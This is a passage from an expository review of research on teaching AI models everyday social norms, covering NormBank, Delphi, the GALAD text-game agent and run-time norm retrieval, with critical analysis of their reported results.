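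This probably explains some of the errors, but there are good reasons to doubt that it explains most of them. Even the Cambodian example is more about knowledge than worldview, because both workers were describing what people do in Cambodia and one of them was mistaken.

Contradictory conditions are another source of error. Evaluators found that 17.5% of situations were not sensible, and recognizing that two conditions can't both hold doesn't depend on a person's worldview. These situations account for up to 17.5 of the 45 percentage points of error if the evaluators also marked them as incorrect.

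Most norms aren't obviously about culture or identity, either. Only 24% mention country, age bracket, education, gender, race or ethnicity, religion, sexuality or social class. Even if evaluators rejected all of these, at least 21 of the 45 points would come from the other norms, provided the sample resembled the whole corpus. People of different ages and professions can disagree about those other norms too, but the Cambodian case isn't a good guide to them.

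Some entries fail for simpler reasons. One pairs the behaviour "drink alcohol in public" with the setting "bedroom", a mismatch that presumably began with GPT-3 and got past the filters. Another labels eating with your hands at an arena "unexpected" when the person's condition "is not 'alive'". This is correct if "unexpected" means improbable, but the label is "taboo" in the released data, which makes the entry look like a prohibition. An evaluator who reads the label as disapproval will disagree with a worker who reads it as low probability, even if they share every belief about the world.

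The explanation could be tested more directly. Ziems and colleagues surveyed the workers on their political leanings and moral values and released the answers with the corpus. If worldview drives the disagreements, workers with similar answers should label situations alike more often than workers with different answers. The paper does not report this comparison.

The 55% figure also fits poorly with the paper's ethics statement, which describes the norms as having answers that a majority can agree on. Each NormBank entry shows exactly which conditions it depends on, but for a randomly chosen entry, the odds that outsiders would accept it are only slightly better than even.

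### What models learned from it in 2023

Ziems and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment with models that are small and old by today's standards. The results are mainly useful as a record of what the structured conditions added at the time.

The NormBank paper first trained models to choose the label, given a setting, a behaviour and its constraints. No setting-behaviour pair appeared in both the training and test data, so the models couldn't rely on memorized answers. The best model was RoBERTa, released in 2019 with 125 million parameters, which had an F1 score of 72.1 and chose the right label 75.4% of the time.

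This score is weaker evidence that models can learn non-monotonic inferences than Ziems and colleagues take it to be, because it is an average over all entries. A model could get many of them right by learning that staff rarely do what customers do, without learning when one added fact should reverse a judgment. A stricter test would change a single condition and check whether the prediction changes when it should, as some tests of exceptions with other datasets do.

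In the next experiment, models received a setting, a behaviour and a label, and had to write the conditions that would make the label true. BART, a 406-million-parameter model trained on NormBank, wrote correct conditions 46% of the time at best. A later version of GPT-3 scored 61% after seeing seven examples in its prompt, compared with 55% for the workers' own entries.

BART's situations were all sensible in its best runs, compared with 82.5% of the workers'. But BART generated an average of 1.62 constraints per norm, against 2.68 for the human entries in this evaluation, and a situation with only one or two constraints is unlikely to contain a contradiction.

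GPT-3 may also have benefited from giving safe answers. Ziems and colleagues found that its answers tended to be more typical and less complete. For example, GPT-3 wrote that leaving a backyard gate open is expected of a homeowner, while BART added that the homeowner might be working outside. GPT-3 also made stranger mistakes. It wrote that drinking milk on an athletic field is unexpected for people who are not the coach and are not hydrating while the weather is warm, while BART wrote that it is unexpected for athletes who are playing sports.

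A general model outperformed the crowdworkers' own entries after seven examples, which raises doubts about relying on crowdworkers, though they were also trying to write unusual entries. Stronger models followed quickly. *NormBank* appeared in 2023, and *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models were more accurate than individual people on the same scenarios.

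The last experiment tested whether training on NormBank helps with other tasks. Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on NormBank and then on a new task, and compared it with a version trained only on the new task. They also tried two other collections in place of NormBank, SocialIQa, which has questions about people's motives and feelings, and CosmosQA, which has questions about cause and effect in everyday life. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

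| New task | No first stage | CosmosQA first | SocialIQa first | NormBank first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas (a moral choice between two options) | 64.3 | 67.4 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| Anecdotes (moral judgment of a real-life situation) | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| SocialIQa | 59.9 | 64.1 | – | 64.2 |
| CosmosQA | 59.8 | – | 63.5 | 61.2 |

NormBank produced a gain of 6.8 points on Dilemmas, but SocialIQa, which has no conditional norms, produced a gain of 6.6 points. Training on almost any questions about social life seems to have helped a small model with this task, so we can learn little from the result about the value of NormBank's conditions. Anecdotes should have been a better fit for NormBank because it covers particular situations, but the gain there was only 0.4 points.

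### Has NormBank rebuilt a formal vocabulary?

Ziems and colleagues admit that NormBank is at its core "a collection of logical operations on unique constraints", and that some situations don't fit this form. AND and OR can in theory express any such logic, but a person may find the formula too difficult to work out, or the list of constraints may become too long for a model to read. Length is much less of a problem now that models accept far longer inputs, but the formulas are still as hard for people to work out as they were in 2023.

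The format also has no way to express order in time. One of the blender formulas used "until" to keep the blender off until the neighbour woke up. NormBank only has AND, OR and "is not", so a worker who wanted to record this norm would have to describe the waiting in the text of one of the values.

NormBank has much in common with a formal vocabulary. In principle, each constraint is either true or false of a situation. About 94% of the constraints workers used fit into the SCENE taxonomy, and in 69% of cases the worker found the exact value in a drop-down menu.

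Workers could also enter a value of their own, and they did so in the other 31% of cases, or about 126,000 times. They wrote their own values for 59% of constraints on what else a person is doing, 33% of those on attributes, 27% of those on the environment and only 9% of those on roles. GPT-3 had evidently listed most of the roles that workers wanted, but no menu could cover everything that a person might be doing. Workers' feedback also led Ziems and colleagues to add a group of conditions on restricted places, such as "adults only", "formal" and "sacred". NormBank workers could add a condition just by typing it, whereas an engineer who adds a proposition to a temporal-logic vocabulary must also build something that detects when it is true.

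Some of the typed values describe whole events. In one entry, asking a store employee for help in the restroom is expected of a plumber whose behaviour is "requesting the janitor to mop the floor while fixing the water leak". This has the form of a single constraint, like "temperature is freezing", but someone has to interpret it, and it fits so few situations that it will hardly ever be useful again.

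Free typing also lets workers word the same condition in different ways. One entry about alcohol has the constraint "location is 'united states'", while an entry about kissing has "country is 'the united states of america'". A plumber has a "profession", an undercover police officer has a "job", and a waiter has a "role". A person can see that these belong together, but a program that compares strings cannot. The wording is consistent only where workers chose from the menu, and there they could express only the conditions it offered. NormBank therefore has some of the limits of a formal vocabulary and some of the inconsistency of plain English, though less of each than a corpus that used only one of them.

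The structure makes the corpus easier to audit. Ziems and colleagues argue that separate fields for roles and attributes help people find and correct prejudice, and suggest that the people a norm affects should have control over it. Someone checking for gender bias can retrieve every norm with a gender constraint and find, for example, that wearing earrings in church is "taboo" for a man. In a corpus of free sentences, they would have to guess which words to search for.

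NormBank states its conditions explicitly, but it has no labelling function to determine which of them hold at a given moment. A machine can only use a condition if it can tell whether it holds. A clock could check "time of day is night", but to check "OTHER's characteristic is 'uncomfortable'", a robot would have to read someone's face and posture.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested planning for simulated robots in 550 scenes where a robot could reach an ordinary goal either politely or rudely, for example by waiting in a queue or cutting through it. Three models planned the robot's actions from images, without any reminder about norms. They reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the relevant norm only 24.7% of the time. Giving one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, five NormBank entries retrieved by a search for the scene helped less than giving it a written description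 of the relevant people and objects, even though the description didn't state any norm. The search may have returned poorly matched entries, but the planner's failures seem to have come less from lacking the norms than from missing the facts in the scene that made a norm apply.

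## What happens when a norm corpus is trained into a model?

A norm corpus does not specify which of its entries apply to a new situation. One solution is to train a language model on the entries, as with Delphi, so that it can judge any action described in ordinary words. A later system, GALAD, uses Delphi's judgments to train an agent that plays text games, where it has to choose actions as well as judge them.

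### Turning rules into questions and answers

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which Jiang and colleagues built by converting existing crowdsourced datasets into questions and answers. A longer, earlier account of the project, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), lists how much came from each source:

| Source | Content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | RoTs and the situations behind them | 1,449,134 |
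| Moral Stories | short stories in which a character follows or breaks a norm | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | online posts, many of them offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS, commonsense section | short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial | 20,948 |

A fifth dataset, SCRUPLES, adds 28,296 items comparing the acceptability of two situations. Jiang and colleagues leave these comparisons out of their main analysis but include them in the total of 1.67 million.

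Social Chemistry 101 supplies 87% of the Norm Bank's items, or about five for every rule of thumb that its workers wrote. Moral Stories also took its norms from Social Chemistry 101 and asked workers to write stories around them. The Norm Bank therefore has a much narrower base than its size suggests.

Jiang and colleagues made about 478,000 yes/no items from RoTs, using software to create extra items by reversing the judgments. For example, the RoT "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became an item with the answer "Yes, it's ok." The reversed item was "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend," with the answer "No, it's ok."

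Lee and Goldwasser also reversed RoTs, but they treated the result as a rule that somebody might hold, whereas Delphi learned to reject it. Rejecting the reversed rule is reasonable when nearly everyone accepts the original, as with the one about trips. When the rule is disputed, the model learns to reject one side merely because a worker happened to write down the other. If a second worker wrote the opposite rule, the model receives contradictory answers.

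The remaining Social Chemistry items separate the action from the judgment, which the model has to supply. For the action "change plans if there's a good reason", Jiang and colleagues made a statement and a question, each with and without the original situation, in which someone is angry about a sudden change of plans. The answer to all four is "It's okay." The added situation gives the model practice with longer descriptions, but it doesn't show a circumstance that reverses a judgment. NormBank's workers supplied such reversals deliberately. Delphi had to learn about exceptions mainly from actions whose wording already included some context, such as speaking loudly in a library.

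The conversion also discarded most of what workers had recorded about each RoT. Jiang and colleagues kept the action, the situation, the wording of the judgment and the social judgment label, which they reduced to good, discretionary or bad. They didn't use the labels for anticipated agreement, cultural pressure or legality, so Delphi can answer "it's rude" without indicating whether most people would agree.

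Even the wording of the judgments is less informative than it looks. ETHICS and the Social Bias Inference Corpus had no written judgments, so Jiang and colleagues took phrases from a list they had prepared for good and bad behaviour. In those items, no one who read the scenario chose one disapproving phrase over another.

### How well did Delphi learn the norms?

Jiang and colleagues started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model that had been trained further on questions about everyday common sense. They expected this to help because moral judgments often depend on facts. To judge whether someone may tell a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, a model needs to know that the socket is dangerous. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about three days to produce Delphi. The common-sense training made little difference, as a version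 of Delphi that started from plain T5 scored within 0.3 points of the main version on every automatic measure.

Delphi's 92.8% agreement with people on held-out items is the average of two scores. Three people rated whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible, and they accepted 91.2% of its answers about actions and 94.3% of its yes/no answers. Delphi chose the exact label for an action (good, discretionary or bad) correctly 80.4% of the time. Accuracy rises to 93.5% if "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer, so about two thirds of its errors were confusions between those two. Such errors are fairly harmless in a system meant to warn against bad behaviour.

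GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30, above GPT-4's 79.5% without examples. GPT-3's score without examples came from automatic classification, while its score with examples came from human raters. Delphi was trained on nearly 1.4 million items drawn from the same sources as the test items and converted with the same templates, so its lead over these older models is weak evidence about other collections and no evidence about current models.

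Delphi needed little of the corpus to do well. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller T5 model on 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 items, and it reached 86.9% accuracy. Training on all of the roughly 1.4 million items raised this to 93.2%. Always choosing the more common of two labels would score about 66% on questions about actions. Presumably, the smaller model had already learned a good deal about everyday norms from ordinary text, and the first thousand or so examples taught it to express that knowledge in the required form.

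The kind of training example also affected the model's score. Jiang and colleagues isolated the simplest descriptions, such as "speaking", by excluding any with words like "if", "while" or "after". These made up about 7% of the training data, and a model trained on them alone scored 87.1%. A model trained on a random 1% of the whole corpus, which included descriptions with more context, scored 89.7% with a seventh as much data. A corpus builder with a limited budget should therefore probably prioritize norms that mention circumstances over collecting a larger number of norms.

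Jiang and colleagues tested how Delphi handles exceptions with 259 handwritten cases, which started from simple actions and added or changed the circumstances. Delphi classified mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay if you live in the middle of nowhere or if your neighbours can't hear the noise. The blender norm is similar, but its written RoT leaves it unclear whether a remote farmhouse is exempt. Delphi correctly made that exception for mowing. It also classified speaking loudly in a library as acceptable because the library is on fire, but as rude if you had lied about the fire.

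Delphi judged 88.7% of these cases correctly, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 when given three examples and 72.6% when given thirty. Jiang and colleagues report a 16.1-point advantage for Delphi, based on GPT-3's lower score. Against the higher score, the advantage is 13.3 points. They also compared how Delphi's and people's judgments changed when a circumstance was added. Delphi's judgment always changed in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it changed by the same amount.

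These results are good evidence that a model can learn unwritten exceptions from written rules, at least those that come readily to mind. They are weaker evidence for unusual cases, because the test is small and uses circumstances that most readers would understand at once. In the published examples, Delphi labeled mixing bleach with ammonia dangerous, but okay "for an experiment", although the mixture gives off the same toxic gas either way. It also made mistakes when people reworded situations or asked about particular social groups.

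### From judging actions to choosing them

Delphi answers questions, so the simplest way to use it to guide actions is to have an agent or a text generator produce several options and let Delphi pick one. Jiang and colleagues did this with stories, using a fine-tuned GPT-2 to generate candidate sentences and Delphi to select the most morally positive one. Across 100 stories, human raters scored the results higher on qualities such as care and fairness than stories from the strongest alternative methods, and found no loss in writing quality.

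An agent that learns by reinforcement is harder to guide. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If the reward measures only success at a task, it does not discourage rudeness or theft.

Before Delphi existed, researchers had trained a model of acceptable behaviour using labels from a comic strip. *Goofus & Gallant* has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name serves as the label. For *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the names with pronouns. They trained BERT, a Google language model, on half the sentences. It classified 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4% before training.

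Twenty people agreed with the comic's labels only 81.8% of the time, but the comparison with BERT isn't quite fair to them. Frazier and colleagues asked people to consider whether each behaviour would be surprising, and Goofus's behaviour is often bad without being surprising. Leaving chores undone, for example, breaks a norm but is common. The question mixed what people do with what they approve of, as NormBank's "unexpected" label later did.

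In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used this classifier to guide agents through three small text worlds. They call the classifier a normative prior because it inclines an agent towards acceptable actions before the agent has learned anything about its task. In one world, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat an informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. The violent route is shorter, so an agent that learns only from task rewards will tend to take it.

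There are two common ways to guide an agent with the classifier's output. In reward shaping, the agent receives a combined reward for doing the task and behaving well. In policy shaping, the task reward stays the same, and the classifier re-ranks the available actions at each step. Al Nahian and colleagues found that policy shaping worked better than adding the rewards together. A sum is difficult to tune because one reward can outweigh the other, or the agent can settle on a compromise that is neither polite nor effective.

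The comic is a limited source of norms because it shows American children in everyday scenes, and its labels don't cover bank robberies. The classifier was also sensitive to how people described an action. To avoid choosing convenient phrases themselves, Al Nahian and colleagues asked 50 crowdworkers to describe the actions in the text worlds. One worker turned "eat carrot" into "He ate the carrot but it was gross." Delphi was trained on a thousand times as many judgments, covering a far wider range of topics, which made it an obvious replacement.

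### How GALAD filters actions

The new approach was tested on Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark of 25 text adventure games introduced in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). In these games, the player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "go north" or "take lamp". The benchmark's creators went through the games' source code and labelled actions as good or bad, for the player or for others, at three levels of severity. The games often reward bad behaviour. In *Zork I*, for example, the player earns points while breaking into a house and taking things.

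In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built GALAD to play these games with Delphi's guidance. Delphi was too large to consult at every step of training, and a game like *Zork I* allows around 100 trillion possible commands per step, too many to check in advance. The researchers solved both problems by using Delphi before GALAD started playing.

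They began with about 687,000 examples from other text games. Each example pairs a context *c*, the text that the player has just seen, with a command *a* that a player or a game-solving program used there. A small language model, about a hundredth of Delphi's size, learned to predict the command from the context. The ordinary loss for this task, which training tries to reduce, is

L_seq = −log P(a | c)

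The loss is large when the model gives the recorded command a low probability, so training pushes the model towards commands that players actually used. Many of those commands were thefts and assaults. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore had Delphi estimate the probability that each command was bad in its context, and multiplied the loss accordingly:

L_AD = λ × (1 − P(bad | c, a)) × L_seq

Here λ is a constant that scales the whole expression. Suppose Delphi gives "knock on the door" a 5% chance of being bad and "smash the window" a 90% chance. The first example has a weight of 0.95 and the second 0.10, so the model learns about nine times as much from the knock. The model has less opportunity to learn that players smash windows, but it isn't penalized for smashing them.

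The formula uses only the probability that a command is "bad", so GALAD's training discourages harmful commands but does not favor good ones over neutral ones.

Reinforcement learning starts only after this model has finished training. At each turn, the model proposes 40 commands, and a separate network learns which of them earn the most points. This network is trained on the game's score alone, without Delphi's judgments. But if the first model rarely proposes stealing the jewels, the agent will rarely get the chance to learn that the theft earns points. With reward shaping, by contrast, the agent can try the theft and learn that the points outweigh the penalty.

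The filter can still let harmful commands through, because a weight of 0.10 is not zero and the model can also build a harmful command from words it learned in harmless ones. If such a command appears among the 40 and earns points, nothing in the later stage discourages the agent from using it again.

### What the filter achieved

Before testing the agent, Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked whether people agreed with the benchmark's labels. They showed crowdworkers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 preceding turns. The workers saw a moral issue in 81% of the moments. They agreed with the benchmark on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, and on the exact combination of label, target and severity only 24% of the time.

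One reason is probably that the original labels don't account for circumstances. They mark breaking into someone's house as bad regardless of what has happened in the game, while the workers read the events leading up to it. After this check, Ammanabrolu and colleagues scored harm by the good-or-bad label alone. Even this label is a rough standard, since it conflicts with the workers' view about a third of the time.

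The table gives the average results over all 25 games. Harm includes harm to the player, and completion is the percentage of available points that an agent earned.

| Agent | Harm | Completion | Harm per unit of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, with no moral guidance | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| CMPS, with policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+, the same with more game data | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
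| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD plus reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD plus policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD plus the benchmark's own labels | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |
| GALAD with Delphi's judgment reversed | 2.20 | 3.49 | 0.63 |

CMPS, the best agent from the original benchmark, used a smaller moral model trained on ETHICS to influence its choice of action at each step. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with CMPS, but this figure matches the last column, harm per unit of completion. Raw harm fell from 1.48 to 1.26, or about 15%. The adjusted measure can be justified because an agent that gets further into a game has more chances to do harm, but a reader who sees "25% less harm" will expect the raw figure.

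GALAD's average completion rate was 3.76%, which is 4% higher in relative terms than CMPS+'s 3.62%. All the agents earned less than 4% of the available points on average, so they had barely begun most of the games. In one transcript that Ammanabrolu and colleagues present as an example of beneficial behaviour, GALAD tries to climb into a microwave oven. The results show that moral filtering didn't hurt a weak player, but a strong player would reach many situations that these agents never saw, including puzzles that might require a theft.

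The averages also hide large differences between games. GALAD did less harm than CMPS in 12 games, more in 12 and the same in one. Nearly all of its overall advantage comes from *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I*, and both agents average a harm score of about 1.26 across the other 22 games. Leaving out GALAD's three best results is a harsh test, but a method that reliably made agents less harmful should have done less harm in more than half the games.

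The comparison with CMPS+ is more favourable to GALAD and arguably more informative. Ammanabrolu and colleagues gave CMPS+ the same additional game transcripts as GALAD, but not Delphi's weights. CMPS+ had a harm score of 2.16, well above that of the original CMPS, because it learned more ways to misbehave from the transcripts. GALAD scored 42% lower than CMPS+, so Delphi's filter apparently removed much of the misbehaviour that GALAD would otherwise have learned from the extra data.

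The other versions of GALAD help explain why. Adding reward shaping cut completion by about a third and still increased harm, which fits what Al Nahian and colleagues found about adding rewards together. Adding policy shaping made little difference to harm. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that it's better to teach an agent what not to do before it starts pursuing points than to balance two aims during training.

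That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The researchers couldn't run the full Delphi at every step, so both forms of shaping used a smaller, less accurate version. When they used policy shaping with the benchmark's own labels, harm fell to 0.45, far lower than with the filter alone, and completion dropped only slightly. Policy shaping evidently works very well with a reliable judge, though this version had the unusual advantage of being guided by the same labels used to score it. The main obstacle was the quality of the moral judgments during play, more than how they were applied.

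In the reversed version, Ammanabrolu and colleagues changed the loss so that the model learned most from commands that Delphi classified as bad. The resulting agent did much more harm than GALAD and also earned fewer points. This is evidence against the common worry that bad behaviour is a shortcut to success, at least in the parts of these games that the agents reached.

### What remains open to inspection

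People can still read the data after training. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer the Norm Bank to anyone who fills in a form, as described in *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, the page that accompanies Delphi's code. A critic can search it for lawnmowers or library manners and object to particular entries. But the training data is different from the rules that the model follows. Delphi's judgment about mowing at night in the middle of nowhere may not correspond to any entry.

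Nobody can trace a decision to a particular rule, either. If Delphi calls late-night mowing rude, a reader may find an RoT in the data about noise and sleeping neighbours, but cannot know whether it produced the answer. In the experiment with 0.1% of the data, the model still got most answers right, so Delphi would often have given the same answer without the entry that seems to explain it. Jiang and colleagues describe the neural model as "otherwise opaque", and later added a symbolic component to make its reasoning easier to follow.

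With GALAD, even more steps separate a worker's RoT from the agent's action. The RoT influenced Delphi, Delphi's estimates changed the weights on examples from other games, and those examples shaped the commands that the agent could choose from. A developer could check one of these steps by saving Delphi's estimate for every example and looking for mistakes. But when GALAD doesn't take the jewels, a developer can tell from the log only that "take jewels" was not among the 40 commands. The filter may have removed it, or the small model may never have learned to suggest it.

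A model can also learn to name a principle alongside its verdict. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) returns to the comic strip and sets models two tasks. They first classify an action as acceptable or unacceptable, then identify the social principle it follows or violates. Readers can dispute a named principle, but the model predicts it separately and could have reached its verdict for some other reason.

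A trained model's norms can be edited, but only in bulk. To correct prejudiced answers, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions that the public had asked Delphi online, and had at least three people check each answer. They added the resulting 200,000 question-and-answer pairs to the Norm Bank and trained a new model, Delphi+. In a test of whether the model affirmed human rights for different groups of people, errors fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Accuracy on the ordinary test hardly changed, so the edit had roughly the intended effect on average, but it did not guarantee any single answer. An owner who changed "5am" to "7am" in one training item would have no reason to expect the model to rule out kitchen noise at 6:30.

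People can still check a model's behaviour if someone supplies a standard from outside the model. Jiminy Cricket labels actions in the games, so it can count every labelled harm that GALAD commits. But it measures agreement with labels, many of which people dispute, and it can only score actions that are already labelled. By contrast, a formula about *fiveAM* and *blenderOn* applies to any log in which a program can identify those two propositions, including logs of situations its author never imagined.

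## Does it help to give a model written norms at run time?

Changing Delphi's judgments about kitchen noise requires retraining it. Conditioning instead adds the norm to the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. A household assistant might receive the request "make me a smoothie" together with the sentence "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", and its owner could change that sentence at any time. A reader can also see exactly which norm the model received, though this doesn't show whether the norm influenced the answer.

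A retrieval system searches a stored collection for norms that fit the case. A norm generator is a model that writes a new one, as the Neural Norm Transformer built by Forbes and colleagues did in 2020. Either can supply an irrelevant norm, so it is useful to know how much the right norm helps before asking how often a system supplies it.

### When the right norm is already known

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) uses 12,000 short stories to test whether it helps to give a model written norms at run time. Each crowdworker chose one of three norms from Social Chemistry 101 and wrote a situation, a goal for one character, and two ways to reach it, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it. Each action also has a consequence. In one story, the norm is that people keep their pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the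 leash for an hour or lets her off it to run around.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, the small model later used for NormBank, to label actions as moral or immoral. They tested it on three selections of stories meant to rule out shortcuts.

| Test stories | Action alone | Action and norm |
|---|---|---|
| Norms unlike those in training | 84% | 92% |
| Actions without telltale words | 79% | 88% |
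| Pairs of actions with similar wording | 80% | 87% |

Adding the situation and the goal raised accuracy to between 90% and 93%. Adding the consequence raised it to 99%, but workers had tended to write pleasant consequences for good actions, so the model could get the answer from the tone of the last sentence.

The norm clearly helped, but under very favourable conditions. The worker had built each story around the norm that RoBERTa was given, and the immoral action was immoral because it broke that norm. RoBERTa had to compare an action with a rule, but never had to choose the rule or disregard an irrelevant one. It was also trained on thousands of stories with norms attached, so the result doesn't show whether adding a norm to the input helps a model that hasn't been trained to use one.

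*NormAd* (2024) contains roughly 2,600 short stories set in different countries, and a model has to decide whether a character's behaviour in each is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.39 when given only the country, 0.52 when also given a general value, and 0.87 when given the rule-of-thumb that matched the story. But a rule helps little if the model can't apply it. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.33 with the country and 0.36 with the rule.

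Choosing an action is harder than judging someone else's. Emelin and colleagues also had BART write an action for a given norm, situation and goal. Human judges found that the action followed or broke the norm, as requested, only 66% of the time. For James, the model wrote about long walks and didn't mention a leash. The figure rose to 83% when the model wrote ten candidate actions and a classifier picked the one that best fitted the norm, and to 89% with a method that also predicted consequences. In 2020, a system therefore needed a separate check on its output as well as a norm in its input.

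### Rules for conversations

Chatbots need norms for situations that nobody has labelled in advance. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) collected 38,000 pairs of a question and a chatbot's reply. The questions came from Reddit's r/AskReddit and the replies from three chatbots of the time. For each pair, three workers each wrote a rule of thumb (RoT) that could explain why the reply seemed acceptable or objectionable, which produced 99,000 distinct RoTs. Workers also judged whether the reply agreed with the rule, how serious breaking the rule would be, and how many people worldwide would accept it. They then wrote a better reply.

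When asked about smoking marijuana illegally, one chatbot answered that it smoked to relax and help its anxiety. The rules of thumb (RoTs) for this reply include "It is bad to use harmful substances", "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs." All three are relevant, but the reply breaks the first two and agrees with the third. Showing a model only one of them therefore largely determines which way its answer should go.

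Ziems and colleagues compared retrieving a rule with generating one. Their retrieval system found the most similar conversation in the training data and reused one of its RoTs. People rated the relevance of the results on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Source of the rule | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Random RoT | 2.37 |
| Retrieval | 3.65 |
| GPT-2, taking the likeliest word at each step | 3.64 |
| GPT-2, comparing several whole sentences | 4.03 |
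| BART, best version | 2.44 |
| Human worker | 4.03 |

The best generator, T5, matched the human workers, but only with the more careful method of choosing words. With the simpler method, it did no better than retrieval. BART's rules were hardly more relevant than random ones. T5 averaged 4.02 at its best, yet the paper also reports that nearly 28% of the best T5 model's rules were irrelevant, scoring below 2. These figures are hard to reconcile, because almost all the remaining rules would have needed a perfect 5 to reach that average.

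These RoTs described replies that a chatbot had already given. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used RoTs to shape the reply itself. It contains 58,137 conversations and 160,295 different RoTs. GPT-3 played someone with a bad idea, and crowdworkers chose or wrote an RoT and based their answer on it. In one conversation, the first speaker wants to cause a panic with a fire alarm. The RoT is "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire", and the worker calls the prank a mean way to waste time.

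Kim and colleagues trained two models on these conversations. Canary reads the conversation, decides whether it needs caution or human help, and writes relevant RoTs. Prost writes replies. They kept the models separate so that developers can update Canary when norms or safety standards change, without retraining Prost.

They then added Canary's RoTs to the prompts of GPT-3 and of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. On 600 conversations that Canary had flagged, people preferred the replies generated with RoTs two to three times as often as those without, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. With the RoTs, GPT-3 matched InstructGPT overall, although InstructGPT had received much more training.

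Writing an RoT before the reply helped Prost less on conversations like those it had trained on, presumably because it had already learned much of what the RoT would add. People preferred the version that wrote an RoT first 29.6% of the time and the version that wrote only a reply 21.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. The difference was larger on offensive Reddit comments, which were new to both versions. The version with RoTs disagreed with these comments 38.7% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the other. An automatic filter also marked more of its replies as offensive, probably because a reply that rejects an insult has to mention it.

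Canary sometimes wrote irrelevant RoTs or flagged harmless talk. Its training results also suggest which corpora were useful. Canary classified 77.1% of conversations correctly when first trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, and 73.1% when first trained on Social Chemistry 101. A plain T5 model scored 73.4%, so the RoTs of Social Chemistry 101 alone did not help with this task.

### Why the applicable norm is hard to find

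A million sentences are easy to store and search. Most systems convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and return the entries closest to the case. But a norm can be close in meaning to a case without applying to it. For the travellers who are all awake at 5am, a search would very likely return the rule about blenders and early mornings, which is on topic but gives the wrong answer because nobody is asleep. That fact decides the case, but it may have little effect on the distance between the embeddings.

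*Align on the Fly* (2023) was an early attempt to guide chatbots with rules retrieved from a large store. The store held 957,778 rules, nearly all of them Chinese laws and regulations, and the system added the closest matches to the model's prompt. On legal questions that GPT-4 had written from the stored rules, GPT-4 answered 84.43% correctly alone, 94.65% with retrieved rules, and 97.81% when given the rule behind the question. Retrieval from a very large collection can therefore work well, and imperfect selection lowered accuracy by only about three points. However, the right rule was easy to find for these questions because each was written from the text of a particular rule. On questions from China's judicial examination, retrieval raised accuracy by about five points, from 57.21% to 62.25%.

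The same method barely helped GPT-4 with everyday norms. Its accuracy on 2,000 NormBank scenarios rose from 56.10% to 56.55%. Across 15 models, the change ranged from a loss of 3.55 points to a gain of 11.70. The store held only 1,000 rules, each GPT-4's explanation of one NormBank entry, so most scenarios probably had no close match. NormBank's disputed labels are also an unreliable standard for measuring accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well searching all 155,000 norms would work.

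The problem remains with a richer collection. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) combined four datasets about national cultures and tested retrieval on the NormAd stories, among other tasks. Several times, the retrieved text matched the country but not the situation, or the reverse, which could lead the model to a wrong answer. Having the model check each text for relevance before using it helped only to a limited extent. They also asked nine people from each of ten countries to rate stories set in their own culture, and the ratings did not differ significantly between stories written with and without retrieval.

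Work on other kinds of rules points to the same cause. *RIMRULE* (2026), which studies AI agents that use software tools, reports that showing an agent every rule is inefficient and noisy, and that general-purpose embeddings handle fine distinctions between rules poorly. It describes rules and requests with the same set of fields and compares those fields. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) has a model rewrite each rule as a condition and an action, and the condition must specify when the rule applies, not just name a topic. NormBank's entries already have such conditions, but most RoTs don't.

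A search can also return RoTs that conflict. The RoTs about marijuana would all be close to a question about marijuana, so distance is no basis for choosing among them. Whoever sets the number or order of results may settle a moral dispute without noticing.

### NORMCRAFT: writing a norm for each case

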